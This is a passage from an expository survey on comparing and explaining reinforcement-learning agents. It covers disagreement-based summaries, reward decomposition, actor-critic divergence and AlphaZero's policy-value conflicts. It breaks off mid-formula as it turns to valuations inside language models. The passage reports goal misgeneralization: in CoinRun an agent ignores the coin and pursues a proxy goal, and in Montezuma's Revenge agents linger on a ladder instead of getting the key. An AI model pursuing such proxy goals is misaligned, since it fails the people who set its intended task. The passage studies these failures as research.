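1. The Leader acts in a simulation. In every state it reaches, the algorithm also looks up the action the Disagreer would take.
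2. If the two actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm records where it goes.
3. The simulation returns to the disagreement state, and the Leader carries on until the next disagreement.
4. After ten simulations, the algorithm pairs each of the Disagreer's paths with the Leader's path from the same state, and ranks the pairs by importance.
5. The agents swap roles and the process starts again, because the Leader determines which states the simulation reaches.

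The user then sees the five most important pairs from each run, with both agents on the screen at once. The algorithm leaves out pairs that overlap too much with others or whose paths meet again just before the end.

To rank the pairs, the algorithm uses action values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The value of a state is the sum of the two agents' valuations:

V(s) = maxₐ Q′₁(s, a) + maxₐ Q′₂(s, a)

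where Q′ is a rescaled action value. If the Leader's path ends in state x and the Disagreer's in state y, the importance of the disagreement is

|V(x) − V(y)|

Amitai and Amir look at where the paths end because a disagreement that seems serious may not matter. Two drivers may choose different sides to overtake on, each thinking the other's choice is a bad idea, yet end up in the same place a few seconds later.

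Adding the two valuations has a less obvious effect. Suppose agent A goes left at the two-road fork because it values the left state at 10 and the right state at 2. Agent F values the left state at 2 and the right state at 10, so it goes right. Agent G values the states as A does, but it also goes right because it has learned the wrong values for the roads, 2 for left and 10 for right. With paths one step long, the importance of each disagreement is as follows.

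| Pair | Left state | Right state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| A and G | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 |

The measure gives the lowest possible score to the disagreement between A and F, which want opposite things, and the highest to G's mistake, although G wants the same thing as A. This happens because Amitai and Amir designed the measure to be high when the agents agree that one of the two final states is good and the other is poor. It works well for showing which agent is more skilled, but it can give low scores to the disagreements that best show what each agent prefers.

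### Two studies with users

Amitai and Amir tested DISAGREEMENTS on both tasks. The first study used the game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and a river. It included the two agents described in the first section, an expert and one with half as much training, and a fully trained agent that was worse at seeing approaching cars and averaged 55,000 points. All three had the same rewards, so the better agent was clearly the one with the higher score.

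Amitai and Amir showed 74 people either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS clips of each pair of agents and asked which agent played better. They expected people to struggle with HIGHLIGHTS, since all the agents were reasonably good, and to do better with DISAGREEMENTS. The results supported both predictions, and the improvement with DISAGREEMENTS was statistically significant for all three pairs. Comments from the HIGHLIGHTS group suggested that many people thought the expert was indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect they got this impression from a single clip in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs.

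The second study used three agents that drive on a busy motorway. All of them lost points for collisions, but they had different rewards otherwise:

- ClearLane gained points for speed and for keeping its distance from the car ahead.
- SocialDistance gained points for keeping its distance from all nearby cars.
- FastRight gained points for speed and for driving in the rightmost lane.

This time, 45 people saw both kinds of clips and had to say which agent gave more weight to a particular trait. The correct answers came from the reward functions, so the study tested whether disagreements in action can reveal differences in reward. Amitai and Amir predicted that people would answer more accurately with DISAGREEMENTS and would prefer it.

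The results were mixed. People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS when they compared FastRight with SocialDistance, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show SocialDistance only in the rightmost lane. On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly. In some of the clips, ClearLane had an empty lane ahead, so it drove faster than FastRight and seemed to care less about keeping its distance. Most people found the two methods equally helpful. Among the others, more people favored DISAGREEMENTS for being helpful and free of irrelevant information, and HIGHLIGHTS for being pleasing to watch.

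Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. But with two comparisons and five clips per summary, a few unrepresentative clips could determine the result. The way DISAGREEMENTS ranks clips may also have contributed to the result. It favours disagreements in which both agents consider the same outcome better, and these reveal little about how the agents' priorities differ.

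### Separating preference from ability

Gajcin and colleagues wanted to find the disagreements that DISAGREEMENTS can rank low. They collect disagreement states in the same way, but keep only those that meet the three conditions in the first section. Let s be a disagreement state, and let o₁ and o₂ be the states that agents 1 and 2 reach from s after following their own policies for up to ten steps.

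- **Confidence:** Turn each agent's action values in s into softmax probabilities and take the highest. The average of the two agents' highest probabilities must exceed 0.8.
- **Similar expectations:** |V₁(s) − V₂(s)| < 0.1
- **Similar outcomes:** |V₁(o₁) − V₂(o₂)| < 0.1

The values V are each agent's highest action values, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the last condition, each agent values only its own outcome, whereas DISAGREEMENTS adds up both agents' valuations of both outcomes.

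A and F meet all three conditions. Each gives its favourite road a softmax probability above 99.9%, values the fork at 1 and then reaches a state that it values at 1. A expects its return from the left state and F from the right one. A and G are also confident and value the fork equally, but G ends up in a state that it values at 0, so the method correctly does not count their disagreement as a sign of preference.

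Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on their lane-merging task. Every car gained 1,000 points for merging and lost 1,000 for crashing. The rest of the reward was a weighted sum of five features, such as distance from the other vehicle and changes in speed. Only the weight on progress, meaning forward movement, differed between cars, and it was 0 for a safety-minded car.

For each weight from 1 to 4, the researchers trained two cars in the same way and a third for only a tenth as long. They compared one of the fully trained cars with the safe car, the other fully trained car and the undertrained car, using 1,000 episodes for each comparison. The table gives the number of disagreements the method attributed to preference, out of all disagreements.

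| Weight on progress | Compared with the safe car | Compared with its twin | Compared with the undertrained car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The twins had the same rewards and the same amount of training, yet they disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. The number of disagreements therefore doesn't indicate whether two agents want different things. At a weight of 1, the twins disagreed almost twice as often as the car and the safe car did, even though the two cars had different rewards.

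To check the zero in the first row, Gajcin and colleagues looked at how the cars drove. The car with a weight of 1 on progress merged behind the other vehicle, as the safe car did, and kept its average speed below its starting speed. The cars with higher weights merged in front. Although the small weight changed the reward function, and the two cars chose different actions in many states, their overall strategy was the same. Merging in front became the better option only with a larger weight.

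To describe the difference in preference, the method then compares the states the two cars end up in. Compared with a faster car, the safe car ended up further back and at a lower speed, which matches the rewards the researchers had set.

These results are encouraging because none of the eight comparisons with a twin or an undertrained car produced a false alarm. But the number of preference disagreements doesn't measure how different two strategies are. It rose from 182 to 927 between weights 2 and 4, although all the cars with these weights merged in front. Several totals are also almost exactly two or three per episode, so many episodes probably repeated the same few disagreements. If so, the 927 cases provide much less evidence than 927 independent ones would.

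The confidence condition also has problems. Softmax probabilities depend on the units of reward, so dividing A's and F's rewards by 8 would reduce their confidence from 99.97% to 73%, and their disagreement would no longer count as one of preference. Rescaling the action values to between 0 and 1 first wouldn't help. The cars have five actions, so the highest possible softmax probability would be e/(e + 4), or about 40%, and no disagreement could pass the threshold of 0.8. The condition also averages the two agents' confidence, so one agent can make up for the other's indecision. If one is 99% confident, the other needs only a little over 61%.

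Failing the test also doesn't mean that two agents differ in ability. They may be close to indifferent between the actions they disagree on, which is why Gajcin and colleagues warn against setting the confidence threshold too low. Such near-ties could account for many of the disagreements between twins.

### What disagreements leave out

DISAGREEMENTS and the method of Gajcin and colleagues both start by collecting states in which the agents act differently, so neither can detect a difference in how agents value states if they act the same. At the two-road fork, A and B both go left, so both methods return an empty list, even though the agents' values for the left state differ by 7 points. Both methods would find the difference if the simulation included the third road, but a user who didn't already suspect a difference would have little reason to add it.

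Trained agents can also behave the same way but differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found sets of policies that visited the same states and chose the same actions but relied on different features of their input. Combinations of these policies were more robust than individual policies when conditions changed. These internal differences need not be differences in how the agents value states, but listing the states where the agents disagree could not reveal them in the original environment.

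When two agents do disagree, potential shaping can distort the comparison of their values. Agent E has A's rewards plus potential shaping, so it acts exactly as A does but values the left state at 1 and the right state at 7. It values the two roads at 10 and 2, so its action values range from 1 to 10. After rescaling, E values the left state at 0 and the right state at 0.67. Replacing A with E in the comparison with F changes both methods' results.

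| Pair | What they do | Importance in DISAGREEMENTS | Gajcin and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | A goes left, F goes right | 0 | Preference |
| E and F | E goes left, F goes right | 1.67 | Not preference |

Rescaling can't prevent this because it only removes a constant added to all of an agent's values, or a positive number multiplying them, and shaping can add a different amount in each state. HIGHLIGHTS avoids the problem because it compares actions within one state, where shaping shifts every action value equally. For example, the fork has an importance of 8 for both A and E.

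The other two methods could also avoid it by including the rewards an agent collects on the way to the final state. Shaping then changes the totals for both paths equally, and E's totals at the fork are the same as A's. A developer would still have to put the two agents' totals on a common scale.

A more practical difficulty is that DISAGREEMENTS requires each agent to value states that only the other agent chose to enter. An agent may have little experience of such states, so its estimates there can be poor. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (2022), reports that a deep Q-network failed to generalise when experiments altered the situations it faced. Lee argues that value and policy networks are unlikely to provide good explanations by themselves, because they were not designed to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

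Lee instead compares the returns that policies obtain. His method calculates how much reward an agent would collect from a given state if it continued as before, and how much if it switched to a baseline policy there. The most important states are those where the switch makes the biggest difference. Both calculations use the same reward function, so shaping lowers both returns equally and has no effect on the difference. But this also means that both policies are measured by a single standard. If that standard were A's rewards, F's choice at the fork would lose as much reward as G's, even though F got what it wanted.

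### Showing what an agent expects

A user can learn more about agents that act alike by looking at the actions they reject. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adapts DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent. Its method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for several steps. COViz shows this path beside the one the agent would normally have taken. It chooses which states to show by comparing how much the agent values the final states of the two paths.

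At the two-road fork, COViz would show both A and B going left and then, as the alternative, going right. The final states differ in value by 8 for A and by 1 for B, so COViz reveals a difference that DISAGREEMENTS misses, although a user would still have to know whether the two agents' units are comparable. Shaping remains a problem because the difference is reversed for E, which values the state it reaches by its second-best action 6 higher than the state it reaches by its best.

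None of these comparisons shows why an agent values a state. *Reward decomposition* addresses this by splitting the reward function into parts and learning a separate action value for each part, c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent chooses the action with the highest total, and a bar chart shows how much each part contributes. The two drivers from the start of the first section take the same exit, one because she dreads motorways and the other because he likes the view. Suppose the exit is worth 8 points more than the motorway to each of them. Their totals can be identical, but all 8 points come from stress for her and from scenery for him. This method can therefore distinguish two agents even when they choose the same actions and have the same action values.

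Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether such charts help people identify an agent's priorities. They compared four kinds of summary, which showed states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, as either videos or still images with bar charts. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pac-Man. Participants said which reward in each pair mattered more to the agent, such as the reward for speed or the one for staying in the right-hand lane.

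The charts improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the charts made no significant difference overall. It may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent, for instance, got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes:

| Summary | Average success rate for this agent |
|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS with charts | 55% |
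| Random states with charts | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% |
| Random videos | 18% |

The confidence intervals for the two kinds of summary with charts overlap considerably, so the advantage of adding HIGHLIGHTS here is uncertain.

The Pac-Man agents also show that a list of rewards can be a misleading guide to an agent's priorities. One agent got 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore determined the agents' priorities by watching them play and examining their action values, rather than by reading the reward function. This gave an advantage to the people who saw charts of those values, so the Pac-Man result partly reflects how the researchers defined a correct answer. They acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task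 too well.

The height of a bar also needs careful interpretation, because adding potential shaping to one part of the reward shifts that part's action values by the same amount for every action in a state. Comparing the same part across two actions is still valid, but comparing different parts of one action may not be valid. People in the driving study could make the valid comparison because they saw bars for all five actions, whereas in Pac-Man they saw bars only for the chosen action.

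Amitai and colleagues later combined reward decomposition with COViz, so people could see both the rewards the agent expected from two actions and where those actions led. In two studies with driving agents, people who saw both understood the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that developers can't simply apply reward decomposition to an existing agent, because they have to build the agent and its reward function for it from the start. The same paper tested a different technique, which alters an image of the game to show what would have led the agent to act differently. This helped people understand agents' strategies, but not choose the right agent for a particular job. A better understanding of what an agent values may therefore not lead to a better choice between agents.

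### Comparing an agent with an updated version of itself

People often compare two agents because one is an update of the other. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if their own feedback has improved an agent. The agent moved around a small grid, where it gained or lost points for collecting coloured balls and lost points for touching lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then proposed the policy that agreed with the most corrections so far, from a set of already trained policies with different priorities.

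An update chosen in this way doesn't always improve the agent. In a control group that received every update automatically, the new policy scored higher on the board where the person had given feedback in 74% of cases, but its average score over 18 boards was higher in only 65%. A policy can agree with more of a person's corrections and still score lower under the rule the person is trying to satisfy.

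The other participants saw the old and new policies side by side before deciding whether to accept the update. Solomon and colleagues varied the board used for this comparison. One group saw the policies on the board they had just given feedback on, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The study included 280 people across the four groups.

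| Situation | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the update lowered the average score over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Correct choices for the feedback board when the update raised the score there | 89.8% | 77.7% |

People who saw the same board were good at recognising a local improvement, but they accepted most of the updates that made the agent worse overall. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. Showing people the largest difference counteracted this tendency, and their final agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. People were about equally satisfied with the explanations whichever board they saw, so asking them which comparison they liked would not have identified the most useful one.

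The evidence on trust is weaker. At the end, participants chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. Those who had seen the largest differences chose the agent more often than the random-board group did, but their lead over the other two groups wasn't statistically significant.

Developers can also choose a change in performance and look for the smallest change in behaviour that would produce it. *BXRL* (2026) describes one such method, COUNTERPOL, which Deshmukh and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adjusts a policy to reach a target return, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep the action probabilities close to the original ones. For a car that has too many collisions, the result might be a policy that slows down more often when another vehicle is close ahead and otherwise drives as before. Someone still has to compare the two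 policies to find this difference, and several equally small changes may reach the target.

COUNTERPOL and the most successful comparison in Solomon and colleagues' study both depend on an agreed measure of performance. Solomon and colleagues found the most revealing board by using the scoring rule they had given participants. A user choosing between a cautious car and a fast one may have no such rule, because she still has to decide how much speed is worth giving up for safety.

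## Agents whose own value estimates and actions point to different goals

The comparison methods in the previous section suit agents that always take the action they value most, because such an agent's values explain its choices. Many trained agents instead use one part to choose actions and another to estimate state values, and the two parts can point to different goals in situations that training didn't cover. In this section, "valuation" means an estimated state value, except where the text refers to a fitted utility.

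### How a critic trains an actor

In an *actor-critic* agent, the *actor* is the policy and the *critic* estimates the return that the policy will get. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the critic usually estimates state values in PPO and action values in TD3 and SAC. PPO, the method behind several of the experiments below, repeats four steps:

1. The actor plays for a while, and the program records the states, actions and rewards.
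2. The program uses these rewards to calculate new estimates of the return from each state, and the critic moves its own estimates closer to them.
3. The program estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the critic expected.
4. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat the others. PPO limits how far each update can go.

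The simplest estimate of the advantage is

r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate. Take agent D, which goes left at the fork 70% of the time. An accurate critic values the fork at 7.6, the left state at 10 and the right state at 2. Going left therefore has an advantage of 2.4 and going right −5.6, so the actor learns to go left more often.

If the critic wrongly valued the right state at 15, going right would seem to have an advantage of 7.4, and the actor would learn to take the worse road. An error about the fork itself does less harm. If the critic valued the fork at 0, the left road would seem 10 points better than expected and the right road 2, so the left would still look 8 points better. In practice, PPO usually adds up the actual rewards over several steps before it uses the critic's estimate, so the rewards can correct some of the critic's mistakes.

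After training, a PPO actor chooses actions from its observations and doesn't use the critic, so deleting the critic wouldn't change the agent's behavior.

During training, though, a bad critic can make an actor much worse. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes a bidding agent that wins nothing if it bids below a certain threshold. In the reference calculation, bids below the threshold were worth about 10 and bids just above it about 15. In the run the paper examines, the critic ranked them the other way round, so it pushed the actor towards bids that never won. Smaller updates may not solve the problem, because they still move the actor towards those bids.

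*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) reports a similar failure in an agent that chooses drug doses for a tumour. The agent first learned to imitate a teacher that cured the tumour, then trained further with SAC. After that training, it gave a low dose from the first step, which controlled the tumour without curing it. In 96% of the states along the teacher's successful course of treatment, the critic assigned a higher value to the failed policy's dose than to the teacher's. This is consistent with the critic's errors causing the actor's failure, but a critic also learns from what the actor does, so the finding doesn't show which failed first.

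### The CoinRun experiments

In both of those failures, the actor and the critic favoured the same bad actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which the actor and the critic seemed to favour different things. The paper gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that competently pursue a proxy goal outside training.

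Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and gives the only reward, 10 points. The researchers trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

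The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the training levels were like this, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and a larger share reduced misses further. The researchers then worked out how often an agent that can't see the coin would bump into it by chance. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level got it slightly more often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them.

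To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also calculated how sensitive the estimates were to each part of the image, and found them at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, although this method couldn't rule out some effect of the coin.

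So far, the actor and the critic could have learned the same proxy goal, since an agent whose goal is to reach the end wall and one whose goal is to move right behave identically in a normal level. The researchers made the wall permeable to tell these two goals apart.

| Possible goal | Coin in a random place | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
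| Reach the wall | Goes to the end | Stays at the wall, or comes back to it |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes through the wall and keeps going |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. They add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

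This conclusion depends on what an agent with the critic's values would do at the wall. An agent that looked one step ahead and acted greedily on those values would stay, because every state beyond the wall has a lower value and no move gives a reward. But a state value is a forecast of reward. In training, the critic was right to value the states beside the wall, because the agent was a step or two away from collecting 10 points. An agent that trusted this forecast might well keep moving right to collect the points.

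An agent that lingers in a high-value state is treating its prediction of future reward as if it were the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that did this in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where a ladder leads towards a key. Their learned reward function rewarded them for reaching the top rung, so they stayed there indefinitely and never got the key. Unlike those agents, the CoinRun agent would have gained nothing by staying.

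Going through the wall is therefore weaker evidence of a conflict than continuing afterwards. Once the agent had passed the wall, the critic's estimates were lower than before, but the agent didn't turn back. Even this evidence is tentative, because neither the critic nor the part of the agent that chooses actions had any training on what lies beyond the wall.

### Later tests of what the parts learn

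Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of choice on a larger scale. They trained 108 PPO agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, and then trained most of them on a second object. They then tested each agent in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen.

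Brown and Young gave each object a score, called a fitted utility, so that the difference between two scores gives the probability of choosing one object over the other. Utilities fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

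Here shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the choice between the gem and the line, so which feature guides an agent's choices may depend on the task. The agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably. An actor can therefore have orderly preferences that reflect its training history, and an observer can measure them without examining a critic.

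*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) compares the choices and value estimates of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. When AlphaZero plays, it uses both outputs to guide a search through possible continuations of the game. Its training improves the two outputs separately and doesn't require them to agree.

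In noughts and crosses, the researchers could check every legal position. AlphaZero played perfectly when using search, but many of its value estimates were badly wrong, especially in positions it had rarely or never seen in training. In one position, it chose a winning move even though its value estimate predicted a loss.

In two larger games, the researchers looked for such positions by forcing AlphaZero to play the moves it ranked lowest. They then collected endgame positions with large errors in the value estimate. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the largest possible squared error is 4.

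| Game | Positions found | Average squared error | Policy-value divergence | Divergence after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses on a 4 × 4 board | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The divergence measures the difference between AlphaZero's move probabilities and those of a softmax agent that looks one move ahead using AlphaZero's value estimates. The remedy is to have AlphaZero sometimes choose its moves during training as this softmax agent would, and to train it on rotated, mirrored or inverted positions.

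However, the divergence exaggerates the conflict. Values run only from −1 to 1 and the softmax has a temperature of 1, so even perfect values give fairly random choices. If one move wins and four lose, the softmax agent picks the winning move only 65% of the time. An AlphaZero that always picked it would get a divergence of 0.43, even though its choice and values agree completely. This may be why a version trained from every kind of position still had a high divergence, despite having far more accurate values. The positions in which AlphaZero plays a winning move but predicts a loss are clearer evidence of a conflict.

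AlphaZero's search hides these problems. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a later account of the same research, reports that the policy network plays imperfectly without search. The perfect play therefore came from combining two imperfect parts, and testing only AlphaZero's results would have missed the errors in both.

### Why the two parts learn different things

An actor and a critic need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent gets a higher reward for accepting a good part or rejecting a defective one than for making a mistake. The run ends when the agent accepts a defective part or when no parts are left.

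The actor's correct choice depends only on whether the current part is defective. The optimal value depends on how many parts are left, because an agent that always decides correctly gets the same reward whether or not the current part is defective. If the critic's network keeps only the information required to predict the optimal values perfectly, it discards the information the actor needs to tell defective parts from good ones.

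Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake earns nothing, γ is 1 and half of the parts are defective. With ten parts left, the best policy earns 10 points. An agent that knows only how many parts are left can't do better than rejecting every part, which earns 5 points on average. Garcin and colleagues describe rejecting everything as the best response in general, but this depends on the share of defective parts. If only a tenth are defective, rejecting all ten parts earns 1 point on average, while accepting them earns about 5.9. In either case, knowing the optimal values perfectly isn't enough to act well.

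In many agents, the actor and the critic share most of a network, which turns an image into a more compact *representation*. Garcin and colleagues measured what happens when each part gets its own network instead. They used *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, separation had these effects compared with a shared network:

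| What the representation helps to do | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a particular training level | −20% | +35% |
| Predict the return from a state | +37% | +41% |
| Tell which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Tell whether one state directly followed another | −96% | +324% |

The actor's network specialised in actions, while the critic's specialised in values and in how states follow one another. Using separate networks also improved performance, even compared with an agent that had a shared network and four times as many parameters.

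The critic's network also held more information about individual levels. On the assembly line, a state's value depends on how many parts the current level has left, but the right decision about a part is the same in every level. Garcin and colleagues prove that the less information an actor's representation contains about which training level it is in, the lower the upper bound on the return it can lose in new levels.

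The actor's network also became 37% more informative about returns, which is surprising because nothing trained it to predict them. The actor might have become better at extracting this information, or its observations might have contained more of it. The share of the available information that the actor extracted didn't change significantly, which supports the second explanation. Through its effect on training, the critic had apparently steered the actor towards situations that reveal more about value. This bias generally made performance worse.

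These results suggest why the actor and critic diverged in CoinRun. The actor could do well in training by moving right and avoiding obstacles, while the critic had to judge how close the coin was, and the end wall was a reliable sign of that. But Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared an image-processing network, with only the last layers separate, so the two can evidently diverge even when they work from the same representation.

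How networks learn values may also contribute. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, which reduces the mismatch between the estimates for successive states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the mismatch is 0.01 if every estimate is 1 too high, but 1.99 if the errors alternate between 1 too high and 1 too low. Training therefore corrects abrupt differences between states first, and Lyle and colleagues argue that this discourages a network from applying what it learns in one state to others.

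They found that such networks generalised less between states than networks trained to improve a policy directly. They compared different kinds of agents, though, and the result for value learning comes from games with frequent rewards, while CoinRun has a single reward per level. The finding makes it plausible that an actor and its critic generalise differently, but it doesn't explain why the critic favoured the wall while the actor moved right.

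### Whether a policy has valuations at all

An actor that doesn't consult a critic might seem to have no values. Researchers who study animals and people have debated a similar question, and some doubt that brains store a numerical value for each action. As an alternative, Bennett, Niv and Langdon proposed in *Value-free reinforcement learning* (2021) that *policy-gradient* methods could serve as a minimal model of how rewards shape behaviour. These methods adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from learned values.

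Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient methods still need values in order to learn. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and J for its expected return, the direction in which a change in θ raises J fastest is

∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

The term ∇log π(a | s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely. The action value Q determines how strongly to make that change, so a method without access to Q has to estimate it. REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, uses the return that followed the action as its estimate. The immediate reward can't replace the return. At the fork, both roads give agent A an immediate reward of 0, so it can learn which road to take only from the 10 or 2 points that come later.

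Fox and Loewenstein suspect that common experiments have obscured this. Many of these experiments offer a single choice with an immediate reward, so the reward and the value are the same. Fox and Loewenstein also point out a symmetry between the two kinds of method. REINFORCE stores a policy and briefly calculates values when it learns, while a value-based agent stores values and works out a policy when it acts.

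In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, researchers fitted two models with the same number of adjustable parameters to the behaviour of nine mice learning to collect a reward. A REINFORCE-type model fitted significantly better than a value-learning model. By Fox and Loewenstein's argument, this result is evidence about what the mice store between attempts, but it doesn't show that they learn without evaluating anything.

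Fox and Loewenstein think that the need for values comes from assuming that an agent maximises its expected discounted return, and that researchers should question this assumption before they argue about methods. They don't claim that brains must represent values. Their argument concerns learning, so it leaves open whether a policy that has stopped learning contains any values.

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, looked for them in PPO agents that play Pong against each other. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic had separate networks. They trained *probes*, small models that try to read a quantity off a network's internal activity, in two ways:

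- **With supervision:** The probe learned to reproduce the critic's own estimates.
- **Without supervision:** The probe saw each moment of the game from both players' points of view. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the two values should add up to zero. The researchers rewarded the probe for satisfying this rule, and penalised it for the trivial solution of always answering zero.

The unsupervised probe found something like a value in the late layers of the critic's network. In the actor's network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was moving towards. These features also reverse when the players swap places, so they satisfy the rule just as well. Only the supervised probe found the value in the actor's network.

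Dumas and colleagues call their work an initial exploration, and it has serious limits. They didn't measure how accurate the probes were. They also didn't properly test a way of removing the two ball features, or examine agents with a shared network. The critic was poor, giving nearly constant estimates until the ball had passed the agent. A commenter suggested creating artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances, to see whether the probe's output changes as an expected reward should.

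Even a better probe wouldn't show that the actor uses a value estimate. The ball's position and direction help predict who will win the point, so a supervised probe may be able to calculate the value from them even if the actor never does. Garcin and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their actor's network contained more information about returns mainly because its observations did. A more direct test would be to alter the value-like activity inside the actor and see whether its actions change.

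### Whether the critic's estimates belong to the agent

One objection to the CoinRun result is that the agent never acted against its own values, because the critic is a training tool and not the agent's valuation. This is largely right for a PPO agent that has finished training, since the critic's estimates have no effect on its actions. The experiment therefore shows that two parts of a training system generalised differently, which is a weaker claim than that an agent valued one thing and pursued another.

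The objection doesn't apply to agents that use their value estimates to choose actions, such as DoubleDQN and AlphaZero. When AlphaZero plays a winning move but predicts a loss, the faulty estimate is one it uses to choose moves.

It also matters whether a PPO agent is still learning. Fox and Loewenstein regard the whole learning algorithm, including the critic, as the agent. If the CoinRun agent had continued to train in levels with a permeable wall, each step past the wall would have led to a state with a lower value estimate and no reward. The critic's estimates would at first have made the actor less likely to go through, until the critic learned that waiting at the wall earns no reward either.

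When comparing two finished agents, it is safest to check whether their value estimates affect their choices. DISAGREEMENTS and the method of Gajcin and colleagues take values from agents that use them to choose actions. For PPO agents, the most readily available values come from the critics, and these could make a disagreement look important or trivial for reasons unrelated to either actor. Lee instead compares the returns that policies obtain, which avoids this problem if the returns come from running the policies.

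## Reading valuations inside language models

A finished chat model has no critic to inspect, so researchers studying how it values something have to fit numbers to its choices or look in its *activations*, the numbers each network layer calculates as the model processes text.

Researchers have looked for two quantities inside language models. The first is a state value, the probability that the model will get a question right if it continues from an unfinished answer. The second is a fitted utility, which measures how much the model prefers an outcome or a task. A model may be able to complete a harmful task and still avoid it, or favour an outcome that it can't bring about, such as a cure for a disease. Evidence about one quantity is therefore weak evidence about the other.

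### The expected success of an unfinished answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, treat writing an answer as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the question plus the text so far, and an action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the value of a state is then

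V(s) = P(the final answer is correct | the text so far)

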